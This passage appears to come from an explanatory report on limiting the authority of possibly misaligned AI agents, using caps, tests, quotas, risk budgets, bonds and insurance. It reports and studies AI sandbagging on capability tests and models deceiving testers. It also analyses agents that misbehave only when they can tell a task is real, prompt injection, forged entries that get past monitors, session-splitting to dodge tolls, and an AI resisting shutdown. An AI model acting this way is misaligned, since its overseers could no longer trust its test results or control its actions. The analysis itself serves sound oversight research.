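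|---|---|---|
| Cap at 0.75 | −0.042 | $2,040 |
| Cap at 1 | −0.052 | $2,280 |
| No cap | −0.063 | $2,500 |
| Fixed action of 0.5, no AI | −0.083 | $2,890 |

The best cap cuts the loss from an uncapped AI by a third, to half of what the company would lose without the AI. So a company can do better with a misaligned agent than with none. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a capable, misaligned agent can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one that can do much less. It also concludes that handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment.

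This cap has a different purpose from the incentive limit, which is meant to make misbehaviour unprofitable. Under a cap of $7,500, the agent still overspends by the full $2,500 whenever the right order is below $5,000. The overseer accepts this because the agent knows which orders should be large. Once the bias reaches 0.5, that knowledge has no value to the overseer. The best cap is then 0.5, the agent always chooses 0.5, and a fixed order would do just as well.

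When the overseer knows only how likely each bias is, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided this is no lower than the largest possible bias. If the agent's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the best cap is about 0.65. That is lower than the 0.75 for a known bias of 0.25, the average of the two, because squaring gives the larger bias more weight. Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove that asking the agent about its bias and basing its permissions on the answer does no better than the single cap, since a biased agent would give whichever answer earned it more freedom.

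### Why a capable AI might fail a test on purpose

An overseer can also test the agent's capabilities before setting the cap. Leading AI companies already attach stricter conditions to models that show dangerous capabilities in tests. A model whose goals would be hindered by those conditions has a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on the tests.

Models have done this in experiments. Bergemann and colleagues cite studies in which models deliberately underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions, and another in which a password hid or revealed a model's abilities. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 during a biology test on which it needed a low score to qualify for release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then suspected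 that the test was really measuring its honesty and submitted correct ones.

In the cap model, an AI's capability k is the highest action it can take. An AI with k = 1 can pass for one with k = 0.8 by failing the hardest tasks, but the weaker AI can't pass for the stronger. A schedule of caps therefore works only if the cap never falls as measured capability rises, because otherwise the stronger AI will score worse on purpose to get a looser cap.

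Suppose a company is equally likely to have either a weaker model with k = 0.8 and a bias of 0.1, or a stronger one with k = 1 and a bias of 0.4. If it knew which one it had, it would let the weaker model place any order it could, up to $8,000, and cap the stronger one at $6,000.

| Rule | Weaker model's limit | Stronger model's limit | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company knows which model it has | $8,000 | $6,000 | −0.042 |
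| Cap depends on the test, stronger model sandbags | $8,000 | $8,000 | −0.049 |
| One cap for both | $7,100 | $7,100 | −0.047 |

Here the company does worse by basing the cap on the test than by skipping the test and setting a single cap, even though that cap is too tight for the weaker model and too loose for the stronger one.

If the biases are reversed, the company wants to cap the weaker model at $6,000 and the stronger one at $9,000. The weaker model would benefit from the higher cap but can't pass the test for it, and the stronger one would gain nothing by failing. Testing gives an average payoff of −0.042, the same as with full knowledge, while the best single cap gives −0.047.

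Proposition 3 of the paper covers any number of capability levels. If the overseer knew an AI's capability, the best cap would be

min{k, 1 − b(k)},

where b(k) is the bias of an AI with capability k. Testing does as well as full knowledge if this expression never falls as k rises, and only then. That is always the case when bias falls with capability. When bias rises with capability, the best that testing can achieve is the payoff from one common cap, a\*. If even the most capable AI has so little bias that its best cap is its own capability, no restriction is necessary. Otherwise a\* solves

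a\* = 1 − √E[b(k)² | k > a\*],

where the average covers only AIs that are able to exceed the cap. In the example, both models can exceed $7,100, and 1 minus the square root of the average of 0.01 and 0.16 is 0.71.

Bias may also rise over one range of capability and fall over another. The overseer should then apply a common cap to neighbouring test results wherever the ideal cap would decrease as capability rises, and keep separate caps elsewhere. For example, if models of middling ability were the most biased, a model that tested as exceptionally capable could still receive a looser cap.

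The value of testing thus depends on whether more capable models are better or worse aligned, and the evidence is mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares smaller and larger models from two families under pressure to meet a performance target. The larger model was safer in one family and less safe in the other. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated the effort needed to keep models equally safe as they grow. In a pilot on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, that effort barely changed with size for truthfulness, and grew more slowly than size for the dispositions that models stated. The results were inconclusive for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for a hidden behaviour planted by the experimenter. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that larger models had much less systematic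 error in synthetic tasks, while their random error fell less. This partly supports a falling b(k), but systematic error in imitating a calculation is different from wanting to overspend.

A company that doesn't know the direction of the relationship should avoid any schedule that rewards a low score. It can also make sandbagging harder. Bergemann and colleagues mention attempts to reveal hidden abilities by adding a little random noise to a model. If such methods worked reliably, the stronger model could no longer pass for the weaker one, and the company could use a schedule that lowered the cap as capability rose.

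### When a weaker AI sets the permissions

People may be too slow to set limits for a very capable AI, so the paper also considers having a weaker AI set them. The weaker AI can't do the task and has a bias of its own, but it can tell how biased the stronger one is, perhaps by reading its reasoning.

Suppose the weaker AI's bias is 0.1, and the stronger AI's is 0.3 with some probability and otherwise zero. If the weaker AI can only approve the stronger one or replace it with a fixed action, it approves in both cases. If it can choose which actions to permit, it restrains a biased AI but pushes an unbiased one towards the weaker AI's preference. If it can set the stronger AI's rewards, it always gets the action it wants, which is 0.1 too high.

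| Chance that the stronger AI is biased | Loss with approval only | Loss with chosen permissions | Loss with chosen rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

Giving the weaker AI more freedom always brings it closer to its goals, but it helps the overseer only if the stronger AI is likely enough to be the worse of the two.

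The paper also constructs a menu of reward schedules that leads the weaker AI to choose honestly if its bias is within a known bound. Each schedule includes a reward for an extreme action. If the weaker AI misstates the stronger AI's bias, the stronger AI sometimes takes that action, which the weaker AI also dislikes. In theory, this produces the right action every time. With a bound of 0.1, however, the extreme action has to be above about 1.56, which would be a $15,600 order when no order should exceed $10,000. A weaker AI that honestly misjudged the bias could also trigger such an order.

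### Restricting how often the AI acts and what it sees

A cap on size helps little with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study an AI that chooses which patients get a treatment. Each treated patient counts as +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and each untreated patient counts as 0. The AI either shares the designer's aim or has the opposite aim. The designer compares the best and worst possible outcomes without assigning probabilities to these two cases.

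The designer knows how often the treatment works in each group of patients, but not which patients it helps. Suppose a group of 100 patients has a 50% success rate, and each treated patient scores +1 if helped and −1 if harmed. Treating everybody or nobody gives a total of 0. If the designer tells an AI with unlimited information to treat 50 of them, an aligned AI picks the 50 who benefit and scores +50, while a misaligned one picks the 50 whom the treatment harms and scores −50. Relying on the AI therefore yields between −0.5 and +0.5 per patient, compared with 0 for ignoring it.

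A quota can greatly reduce the worst-case loss. If only 10 of 100 patients would benefit from treatment, a misaligned AI without a quota would harm the other 90, whereas one with a quota of 10 could harm only 10. But as long as the AI's information is unlimited, each further reduction in the worst-case loss reduces the best-case gain by the same amount. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should then ignore the AI.

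Limiting what the AI knows can improve the trade-off between possible gain and possible loss. In the group with a 50% success rate, suppose the AI gets information that may identify patients who are certain to benefit but can't single out anyone with less than a 37.5% chance of benefiting. The designer also cuts the quota to 20. An aligned AI treats 20 patients who benefit and scores +20. The worst a misaligned AI can do is treat 20 patients with a 37.5% chance of benefiting. On average, 7.5 of them benefit and 12.5 are harmed, for a score of −5. The possible gain is now four times the possible loss, and this combination of information and quota is best for a designer who gives the worst case 64% of the weight.

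The restriction deliberately depends on how often treatment works in a group. Where treatment usually fails, the AI is allowed to learn who is certain to benefit but not who is certain to be harmed. Where treatment usually works, the AI is allowed to learn who is certain to be harmed, so that it can leave them out, but its information about who is certain to benefit may need to be limited. If treatment works exactly half the time, either version works equally well.

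In Fudenberg and Liang's example, the designer should delegate the three age groups in order of how close their success rates are to 50%. The last column follows from their formula.

| Age group | Success rate | Distance from 50% | Rely on the AI if the worst case has less than this weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 6 points | 90% |
| 40–75 | 70% | 20 points | 71% |
| Over 75 | 10% | 40 points | 56% |

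Among the over-75s, treating nobody is right nine times out of ten, so an aligned AI can add little. The designer also has less protection in this group, because the average chance of success is 10% and no restriction can guarantee that the patients the AI picks have a better chance than that, however little it knows. Each treatment by a misaligned AI therefore causes an average loss of at least 0.8. In the youngest group, suitable restrictions can reduce this loss to about 0.11.

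A company could apply the same reasoning to purchases. It would first delegate the kinds of order that its managers approve about half the time, and hold back those they almost always approve or refuse. A 50% approval rate is the right place to start only if a good order gains as much as a bad one loses. If a bad order loses nine times what a good one gains, the company should start with orders that turn out well about 90% of the time.

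This ranking does not depend on the size of the stakes. Multiplying all the gains and losses in a group by 1,000 leaves its cut-off weight unchanged, so a designer who followed the rule would delegate $10,000 orders as readily as $10 orders with the same success rate. Anyone who can't afford the worst case also needs an exposure limit.

The restriction on information may also be hard to enforce. A company can withhold a supplier's complaint record from its agent, but the agent may infer much of it from delivery dates and prices. Fudenberg and Liang let the designer choose any bounds on what the AI can learn, but leave open how to derive them from a real dataset. The quota is easier to check because an auditor only has to count.

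### Tests that the AI can't tell from real work

Testing an AI's aims is harder than testing its ability, for the same reason that a patient agent's clean orders prove little. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests before it handles 10,000 real tasks. The passes are strong evidence of alignment if a misaligned assistant would misbehave at random, but no evidence if it can recognise the tests and behaves well only in those.

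An AI can behave differently during checks without planning ahead. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which the researchers wanted to avoid fast replication and checked for it at particular times. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly during the checks and fast the rest of the time.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, propose making the tests and the real task look the same to the AI. A developer can start an AI many times from the same state, so it remembers none of its earlier runs. The AI knows that tests exist, but it doesn't know whether it is in one. The overseer gives it the real task only if it behaves well in every test.

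A misaligned AI in this model gains r if it misbehaves in real use, loses 1 if it behaves well in real use, and gets 0 if the overseer rejects it. Since every run looks the same, it has to behave well with the same probability x each time. On average it gets

x^N × [r(1 − x) − x].

An AI that always misbehaves (x = 0) fails its first test. One that always behaves well (x = 1) gets the job but never does what it wants. Its best choice is in between:

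x = N/(N + 1) × r/(r + 1).

With r = 9 and ten tests, the AI behaves well 82% of the time and has a 13% chance of passing all ten. With more tests, it behaves well slightly more often in each one, but its chance of passing them all still falls towards zero. Chen and colleagues call this screening.

An AI that deceives its overseers here forgoes reward. Each time it behaves well in order to pass, it may be giving up its only real opportunity to misbehave. If it knows it is being tested, it gives up nothing by behaving well.

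### How much the AI may notice

Recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough tests, screening still works on an AI that has clues about whether it is being tested, as long as every clue it might see in real use also turns up regularly in tests. But the number of tests needed can be very large. The table uses their formulas with r = 9, and the last column assumes a clue that distinguishes tests from real use with 99% accuracy.

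| Tests | Chance of passing, no clues | Chance of passing, 99% accurate clues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 37% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 13% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 0.2% |

Fifty tests are plenty if the AI cannot tell tests from real tasks. If it has clues that are 99% accurate, the overseer needs about 5,000 tests for the same result. An overseer who ran fifty tests without knowing about the clues would let through three in five misaligned AIs, and each of those would misbehave whenever it believed the task was real.

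Screening is even harder when some real tasks contain unmistakable proof that they are real, such as a reply from a supplier that no tester could have faked. A patient AI can behave well whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when it has proof. Chen and colleagues show that screening fails once the share of real tasks with such proof reaches 1/(r + 1), which is 10% for r = 9 and 1% for r = 99. Above that threshold, the AI passes every test, however many there are.

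Higher stakes therefore make the tests less reliable, because a larger possible gain makes it worthwhile for a misaligned AI to wait for rarer proof that a task is real. If an overseer knew that 1% of real tasks contained such proof, tests could screen out a misaligned AI only while its gain from misbehaving was less than 99 times what it lost by behaving well, so the quality of the tests limits how high the stakes can be. But nobody has measured r for an AI model, and the share of tasks with proof is hard to estimate if the AI notices things that the testers don't.

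The tests also have to resemble the work and have clear results. A tester can simulate a $50 order for brake pads and check the outcome in a minute. A year-long negotiation with a supplier is much harder to simulate, and people may disagree about whether the agent handled it well.

### Hiring an AI that is known to misbehave

If a misaligned AI wants the job badly enough, the overseer may still be able to use it. With r = 9, the AI will accept behaving well up to 90% of the time, because one misdeed makes up for nine good deeds. If a good order is worth as much to the company as a bad one costs, the company profits from any agent that behaves well more than half the time. It can announce that it will use any agent that behaves well in slightly less than 90% of many tests. A misaligned agent then behaves well at that rate in both tests and real use, because it can't tell them apart. The company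 gains about 0.8 per order on average, compared with 0 if it rejects the agent. Chen and colleagues call this disciplining.

Disciplining works only if the company keeps its promises to use an agent that fails about a tenth of its tests and to reject one that fails more. Without a binding promise, a company that expected to profit from an agent it knew to be misaligned would use it regardless of the test results, so the agent would have no reason to behave. The high tolerance for misconduct also makes disciplining unsuitable for preventing serious harm. If one bad order loses 100 times what a good one earns, the agent has to behave well more than 99% of the time, and a misaligned agent will do so only if r is above 100.

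Screening doesn't need a binding promise if the AI has no memory of earlier runs. If it remembers them, the overseer could commit to a random number of tests, so that the AI never knows which task will be real. But the overseer would then have to put the AI to work when the random draw required it, even at a stage where a misaligned AI was certain to misbehave. An overseer who could reconsider would refuse, and Chen and colleagues prove that tests are then worthless. A trial period for a purchasing agent has the same weakness if the agent keeps its order history, because it can then remember its earlier runs.

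A misaligned AI is much easier to deal with if it would rather behave well than not be used at all. The overseer can then get it to behave well practically all the time, with or without a binding promise. The model's conclusions therefore depend on whether an AI has this preference, which researchers can't yet determine from its internals.

### What an overseer would need to know

Each model sets a limit based on facts about an AI that an overseer rarely has. Setting the cap requires knowing the distribution of the AI's bias, and setting caps by test results also requires knowing how bias changes with capability. Screening depends on r, and the number of tests also depends on the prior probability that the AI is misaligned. Fudenberg and Liang avoid probabilities of misalignment, but the designer still has to decide how much weight to give the worst case. In their example, the designer delegates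 some groups and not others at any weight between 56% and 90%.

All three also assume that the AI's aims stay the same. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's measured preferences can depend on its instructions, and say their results should then apply to a given set of instructions. But a purchasing agent reads new text all day, including text from suppliers. Suppose the company has correctly estimated a bias of 0.1 and set the cap at 0.9, and then a prompt injection raises the bias to 0.4. The company's payoff drops from −0.009 to −0.102, which is worse than the −0.083 it would get without an AI. With a cap of 0.6, the payoff would have been −0.027 before the attack and −0.075 during it. An overseer who isn't sure an agent's aims will stay the same should set the cap for the worst bias that seems plausible, and accept a somewhat less useful agent the rest of the time.

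An agent's aims and abilities may also change over a longer period. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the cap model to an agent whose characteristics evolve and whose test results affect its later permissions. In one worked case, the agent's initial hidden characteristics gradually lose their influence, and the part of the restriction they made necessary fades too. The part needed because the agent can act unobserved may remain. The model therefore supports granting autonomy in stages, but the right amount of autonomy doesn't have to rise at every stage.

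A cap also needs a quantity to limit, such as order size, trading position or computing budget. Deleting a database or emailing a customer list to a competitor has no obvious place on a scale from 0 to 1, and a $7,500 spending cap prevents neither. An overseer can forbid such actions outright, which is a cap of zero, but the formula for the best cap doesn't help decide when to allow them.

None of the models includes what it would cost the AI, in money, to deceive its overseer. In the cap model, an AI can't take a forbidden action. Fudenberg and Liang's AI always keeps to its quota, and in the testing model, the overseer recognises every bad action in a test. At Société Générale, by contrast, the trading limit was strict, and a false entry was enough to get around it. The formula 1 − b gives the best cap for an AI that stays below it and places real orders, but it leaves out the possibility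 that the AI could pay to get a sham order past the monitor.

The two answers can be far apart, as in the purchasing agent example. With a bias of 0.25, the best cap is $7,500, but the incentive limit with a $200 forgery, a 90% monitor and no penalty was $2,000. With a $7,500 cap, the agent would make an average profit of $550 each time it tried to send that amount to a sham supplier, so the company should use the $2,000 limit.

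## Risk budgets, bonds and insurance for AI agents

A company that limits each order to $2,000 still doesn't know how much all its agents could lose together. Some recent proposals add up the possible losses and ration the total. Others require someone to post a bond or pay an insurance premium before an agent starts work, to cover losses if something goes wrong.

### Adding up expected losses

*Delegation Risk*, an online framework for managing AI systems, multiplies the probability of each possible harm by the damage it would do and adds up the results. Its worked example is a research assistant made of three programs. One summarises papers, one deploys code and one coordinates the other two.

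| Program | Harm | Probability | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Misrepresents a paper | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summariser | Leaks confidential data | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 |
| Deployer | Deploys faulty code | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong program | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
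| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |

The total is $1,770, within the organisation's budget of $2,000 a month. Since the deployer accounts for $1,100 of it, the organisation adds a verifier that catches 99% of malicious code. That cuts the expected loss due to malicious code from $100 to $1 and the total to $1,671. The framework gives the new total as $671, apparently because it leaves out the $1,000 for faulty code.

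Expected loss is a poor guide to the worst case. *Delegation Risk* compares its example with a nuclear plant, where a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a $10 billion accident gives an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The research assistant's budget of $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year, is more than twice that. Yet if every harm in the table happened once, the organisation would lose about $1.2 million, compared with $10 billion for the nuclear accident.

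The probabilities also assume that the programs aren't trying to do harm. One in 10,000 may be a fair estimate for an honest deployer that an outsider occasionally compromises. But if a misaligned deployer attempts a malicious deployment every month and the verifier misses one in a hundred, the expected loss is $10,000 a month, five times the whole budget.

### Charging for authority to act

The sum is harder to calculate when agents can create other agents. A coding agent may start several helpers to diagnose a fault, and each helper may start more. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a shared budget for such systems, called Progressive Risk Vesting.

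Helpers work in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent them from causing the harm in question. They can create as many further helpers as the computing budget allows without using any of the risk budget. When a helper asks to do something irreversible, such as deploying code or sending a payment, a gatekeeper program estimates the chance that the action will cause a catastrophe and deducts that chance from the shared risk budget. If too little is left, the gatekeeper refuses the request. Even requests that a person has approved must go through the gatekeeper and use up some of the risk budget.

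With a budget of 5% and an estimated risk of 1% per action, the system can carry out five irreversible actions. The chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is at most the sum of the separate risks, 5%, whether the helpers fail independently or together.

A system can explore more if only its actions count against its risk budget. In Wang's simulation of 200,000 tasks, the system compared several candidate solutions and carried out the one with the best score. If every helper used up 1% of the budget, the system could compare only five candidates. If only the helper that acted counted against the budget, the system did best with fourteen candidates, and the average result was 5.75% better.

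The guarantee holds only if each risk estimate accounts for how the system picked that helper. Suppose half of all helpers are harmless and the other half have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe per action. An estimate of 1% is right for a helper picked at random, but if the parent agent mostly delegates difficult cases, and so mostly uses the riskier helpers, the true risk is close to 2%. Five actions could then carry a total risk of nearly 10%. A monitor that is right on average would therefore let the system exceed its risk budget.

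Wang also models a case with no fixed budget, where authorised helpers can authorise others. The outcome depends mainly on how many others each helper authorises on average.

| Helpers authorised by each helper, on average | Chance of catastrophe if each has a 0.5% risk | Chance if each has a 0.001% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

If each agent authorizes 0.6 helpers on average, the chain of authority dies out after an average of 2.5 agents, including the first. At 1.4 helpers, there is a 51.1% chance that the chain never dies out. If it never does, some helper will eventually cause a catastrophe, however small the risk from each one. Making every helper 500 times safer reduces the overall risk by less than one percentage point.

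Real systems don't run forever, so the 51% is an idealisation, but the model still gives operators a simple figure to watch. If each authorised helper generates three candidates, it should authorise fewer than a third of them on average. A low authorisation rate doesn't protect against a defect that all the helpers share. If there is a 1% chance that they share a defect certain to cause a catastrophe, the overall risk is at least 1% even when the chain is short.

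### Ten thousand copies with a small cap

A company itself can also start many copies of an agent, so a low cap on each copy can still allow a large total loss. If a retailer runs 10,000 copies of a purchasing agent, each with a cap of $500, together they can lose $5 million.

If each copy independently has a 1% chance of losing its $500, about 100 will, for a total loss of about $50,000, and the total will hardly ever exceed $65,000. If instead one flaw has a 1% chance of making every copy fail, the expected loss (probability times damage) is still $50,000, but the retailer loses either nothing or $5 million.

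Copies also make deception cheaper. If the same $200 forgery can fool every copy's monitor, the $2,000 incentive limit applies to the copies' combined orders. Split among 10,000 copies, that limit is 20 cents each.

A shared budget works better than a lower cap on each copy. A retailer that runs 10,000 copies and can bear a loss of $50,000 would have to cap each one at $5, which is too little to buy most spare parts. With a shared budget, all the copies can compare suppliers and draft orders, while a single account pays for at most 100 orders of $500 before someone reviews them. The running total has to be kept outside the copies, because otherwise each one could start its own count from zero.

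### How a bond can replace checks

A budget limits the loss, while a bond is meant to discourage the behaviour that causes it. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how to keep officials from taking bribes. An official who stands to lose a large sum on dismissal has a reason to stay honest even if the government seldom checks. The government can pay officials more than they would earn elsewhere and recover the extra pay by charging an entrance fee.

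In the purchasing example, the bond is the penalty F. The table shows how large F must be to make deception unprofitable on a $10,000 order if the forgery costs $200 and the agent counts a forfeited bond as a loss.

| Chance that the monitor stops a bad order | Bond needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $889 |
| 50% | $9,600 |
| 10% | $88,000 |
| 1% | $970,000 |

In theory, an employer could therefore save nearly all the cost of checking by demanding a large enough bond. Dickens, Katz and colleagues derive this result from a simple model in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (1989). In their model, the employer spends nothing on monitoring and relies on the small chance of discovering misconduct during ordinary management.

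Real employers do almost the opposite. Bank of America used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor 3,500 employees in its credit card division. Dickens and colleagues find the most plausible explanations to be legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale. They also consider that workers may not have enough cash for a bond, but employers rarely take even what workers could afford. Another possible explanation is that an employer might accuse honest workers in order to keep their bonds. Giving forfeited bonds to charity wouldn't fully solve this, because the employer could still use the threat to make people work harder.

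An AI agent has no savings to pledge, so its developer or operator would have to post the bond. The risk of false accusations would remain. A developer that posted $970,000 to guarantee $10,000 orders would give its customer a strong reason to claim that a good order was bad. If a monitor stops 90% of bad orders, an $889 bond is enough, and the customer has much less to gain from a false claim.

American pension law requires bonds that are small compared with the money at stake. The US Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2008-04* (2008) explains section 412 of ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. Anyone who handles a plan's money must have a bond of at least 10% of the amount handled, with a minimum of $1,000. The law usually caps the required bond at $500,000 per plan, or $1 million if the plan holds the employer's own securities. Someone who handles $50 million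 may therefore need a bond of only $500,000, or 1%.

A 10% bond would be a weak deterrent on its own. For a thief who could take everything and had nothing else to lose, it would make theft unprofitable only if the plan stopped at least 91% of attempts. The bond is mainly meant to compensate the plan. A surety company pays the plan if a bonded person steals from it, and the plan may buy the bond with its own money. Deterrence comes mostly from the threat of prison and a lost career.

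The ERISA rule bases the required bond amount on how much money a person handles, so the plan can calculate it without judging that person's honesty. An overseer of AI agents would want the same feature. The rule also forbids letting people who need a bond handle the money before they have one. But it applies to natural persons, even when the plan hires a firm, and the bond covers only fraud or dishonesty. A plan that let an AI agent make payments would need separate cover for the agent's mistakes.

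### Escrow and underwriting

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating their customers. The rules for a job depend on whether the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result.

If the agent is only preparing slides or a report, the customer can lose no more than the fee. The standard therefore uses escrow, in which a third party holds the fee until an evaluator accepts the work. If the agent trades or exchanges currency, the customer can also lose the money the agent handles. The fee still goes into escrow, and the customer can also buy cover from an underwriter, which promises to reimburse certain losses in return for a premium. The underwriter may ask the agent's provider for collateral.

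In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium 20 cents and the collateral $1. If the exchange succeeds, the provider receives the fee and gets the collateral back. If the agent sends the money to the wrong account, the customer gets the fee back and can claim the $10 from the underwriter, which can use the provider's collateral towards the cost. If the customer declines the cover or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if a person explicitly accepts the whole risk.

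These payments depend on the evaluator's decision. In the example, the evidence is a bank receipt submitted by the provider's agent, so the deception cost is the cost of forging a convincing receipt, unless the evaluator gets the record directly from the bank.

Hua and colleagues tested the underwriting rules in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The average job put about $112 at risk and had a 15% chance of failure. Customers estimated the risk from 100 past jobs and wanted cover if their expected loss exceeded the premium. The more collateral the underwriter demanded, the less likely providers were to post it. When a provider refused, half the customers cancelled and the other half went ahead without cover.

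The researchers then varied the margin, the amount the underwriter adds to its expected claims when setting the premium. With no margin, customers chose cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. With a 100% margin, they chose it for 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

These reductions don't count the premiums customers paid. If the underwriter charges no margin, premiums match its payouts on average, so customers as a group gain only from the providers' forfeited collateral and from risky jobs that don't go ahead. Across the margins tested, the share of jobs that failed fell by 12% to 23%. The rest of the 61% reduction is money that customers paid in and got back.

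With no margin, the underwriter also ended the simulation $1,412 in debt. It knew each provider's true failure rate, so it should have broken even on average, but it had no buffer against a run of large claims. The debt is small compared with the roughly $560,000 at risk across all the jobs, and another simulation might have ended in profit. With a 10% margin, the underwriter finished $3,419 ahead, and with 60% it made $9,431, the most in the test.

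Misjudging risk cost the underwriter far more than charging no margin. An underwriter that mistook every risky job for a safe one charged nothing for cover and ended $67,483 in debt. Customers' simulated losses fell by up to 91% in this case, but a real underwriter would have run out of money before paying all the claims.

The simulation also assumes that jobs fail independently and that each provider has a fixed failure rate. If a flaw in a shared AI model made 200 average jobs fail at once, claims could reach $22,400, more than twice the underwriter's best result. A fixed failure rate also excludes agents that behave well until a job is valuable enough to steal from.

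Hua and colleagues regard estimating the risk, rather than designing the payments, as the main difficulty. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), they try to use an agent's observed behaviour, where it is deployed and how much its customers could lose to derive the figures an insurer needs. They note that cyber insurers already deal with sparse incident data and with losses that hit many clients at once. An insurer of a new agent has the same problems and no claims history.

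### A toll on each risky action

The Agentic Risk Standard prices a whole job. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the insurance researcher Hao-Hsuan Chen proposes pricing each action that has outside effects. The toll for an action is its risk minus the risk of a safer substitute. The substitute for sending an email is saving a draft, and for paying an invoice it is preparing the payment for approval. If paying carries a risk of $30 and preparing the payment a risk of $2, the toll is $28. The contract fixes the substitute in advance so that the operator can't choose one later to reduce the toll.

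The agent starts with a budget for tolls. Before each action, a gate estimates the toll, deliberately erring high, and compares it with the remaining budget. If too little is left, the gate blocks the action, carries out the substitute or asks a person. As in Wang's scheme, the deduction comes before the harm can happen. But Wang's budget counts the probability of one defined catastrophe, while Chen's can also include ordinary losses such as a mistaken refund. Neither budget compensates the customer unless an insurer or someone else backs it with money.

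Chen's toll rises with the agent's total exposure, so the agent can't save by splitting a large action into small ones. Suppose the total toll on orders worth E dollars is E²/1,000,000. The toll on a single $10,000 order is $100. If the agent places twenty $500 orders instead, the toll rises from 25 cents on the first to $9.75 on the last, and the total is still $100. But if the count restarts with each session, the agent can open a new session for every order and pay only $5 in total.

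The contract therefore has to count orders from different sessions, related companies and helper agents together. Chen warns that simple designs don't do this by default. The toll also needs a forecast of what would happen after the action and after its substitute. The forecast could come from a simulator or records of past actions, but both may omit the kind of deception a misaligned agent would choose.

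### Whether a penalty can deter an AI

Bonds and collateral deter only those who care about losing them. In *Governing AI Agents*, a study of how agency law applies to AI, law professor Noam Kolt (2026) doubts that AI agents care. Profit shares and fines influence people because people want money. An AI agent pursues whatever its training has led it to pursue, which need not include money, freedom or a good reputation.

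A developer could try to train an agent to care about its own money, but as Kolt points out, the agent would then have a reason to put its own balance ahead of its customer's interests, which is the conflict that penalties are supposed to solve. An agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Penalties also don't fix incompetence, such as when an agent orders the wrong brake pads because it misreads the catalogue.

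Enforcement is also difficult. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that nobody can sue an agent, and that termination is the only meaningful consequence it faces for breaking a contract. Kolt adds that termination may do too much harm to a business that depends on the agent, and that a capable agent might resist it. The threat is weaker still if the agent has copies, because switching one off may matter little to it when the others can still pursue its aims.

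Some AI models respond to consequences. In the sandbagging experiments described earlier, models did worse on purpose after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. The threat of shutdown or retraining might therefore deter some misaligned agents. But in the same experiments, models avoided a penalty by deceiving the tester. The experiments also don't measure how much a model would give up to avoid being shut down, which an overseer needs to know to put a value on F.

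A bond can still influence the people behind the agent. Suppose a better monitor costs $3,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50,000 loss from 10% to 2%. It reduces losses by an average of $4,000 a year, so an operator that has to cover the whole loss will buy it. If the operator's bond covers only $10,000 and the customer bears the rest, the monitor reduces the operator's losses by only $800 a year, and the operator has no financial reason to buy it. Full insurance also removes that reason, unless the insurer charges less for agents with good monitors.

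This is a good argument for requiring bonds from developers and operators. But the bond affects the agent only through what they do, such as buying a monitor that is harder to fool. In the formula for the incentive limit, the bond can raise the detection probability p or the deception cost c, but it doesn't give the agent a penalty F.

*Making deals with early schemers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests giving the AI itself something to lose. Schemers are misaligned AIs that hide their aims and plan strategically. The developer would offer to pay a schemer if it revealed its misalignment, stopped sabotaging safety research and reported the security flaws it knew of. Because an AI isn't a legal person and can't enforce a contract, the money would go to a foundation whose trustees represented its interests. Most of it would stay in escrow until people had better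 tools for judging whether the AI had kept to the deal.

The proposal is aimed at AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI can expect to be replaced soon by more capable successors that may not share its aims, so even a modest payment could be better than its alternatives. A more powerful AI might ignore the offer or demand an enormous price. The AI also has to want something that people can provide cheaply and are willing to provide.

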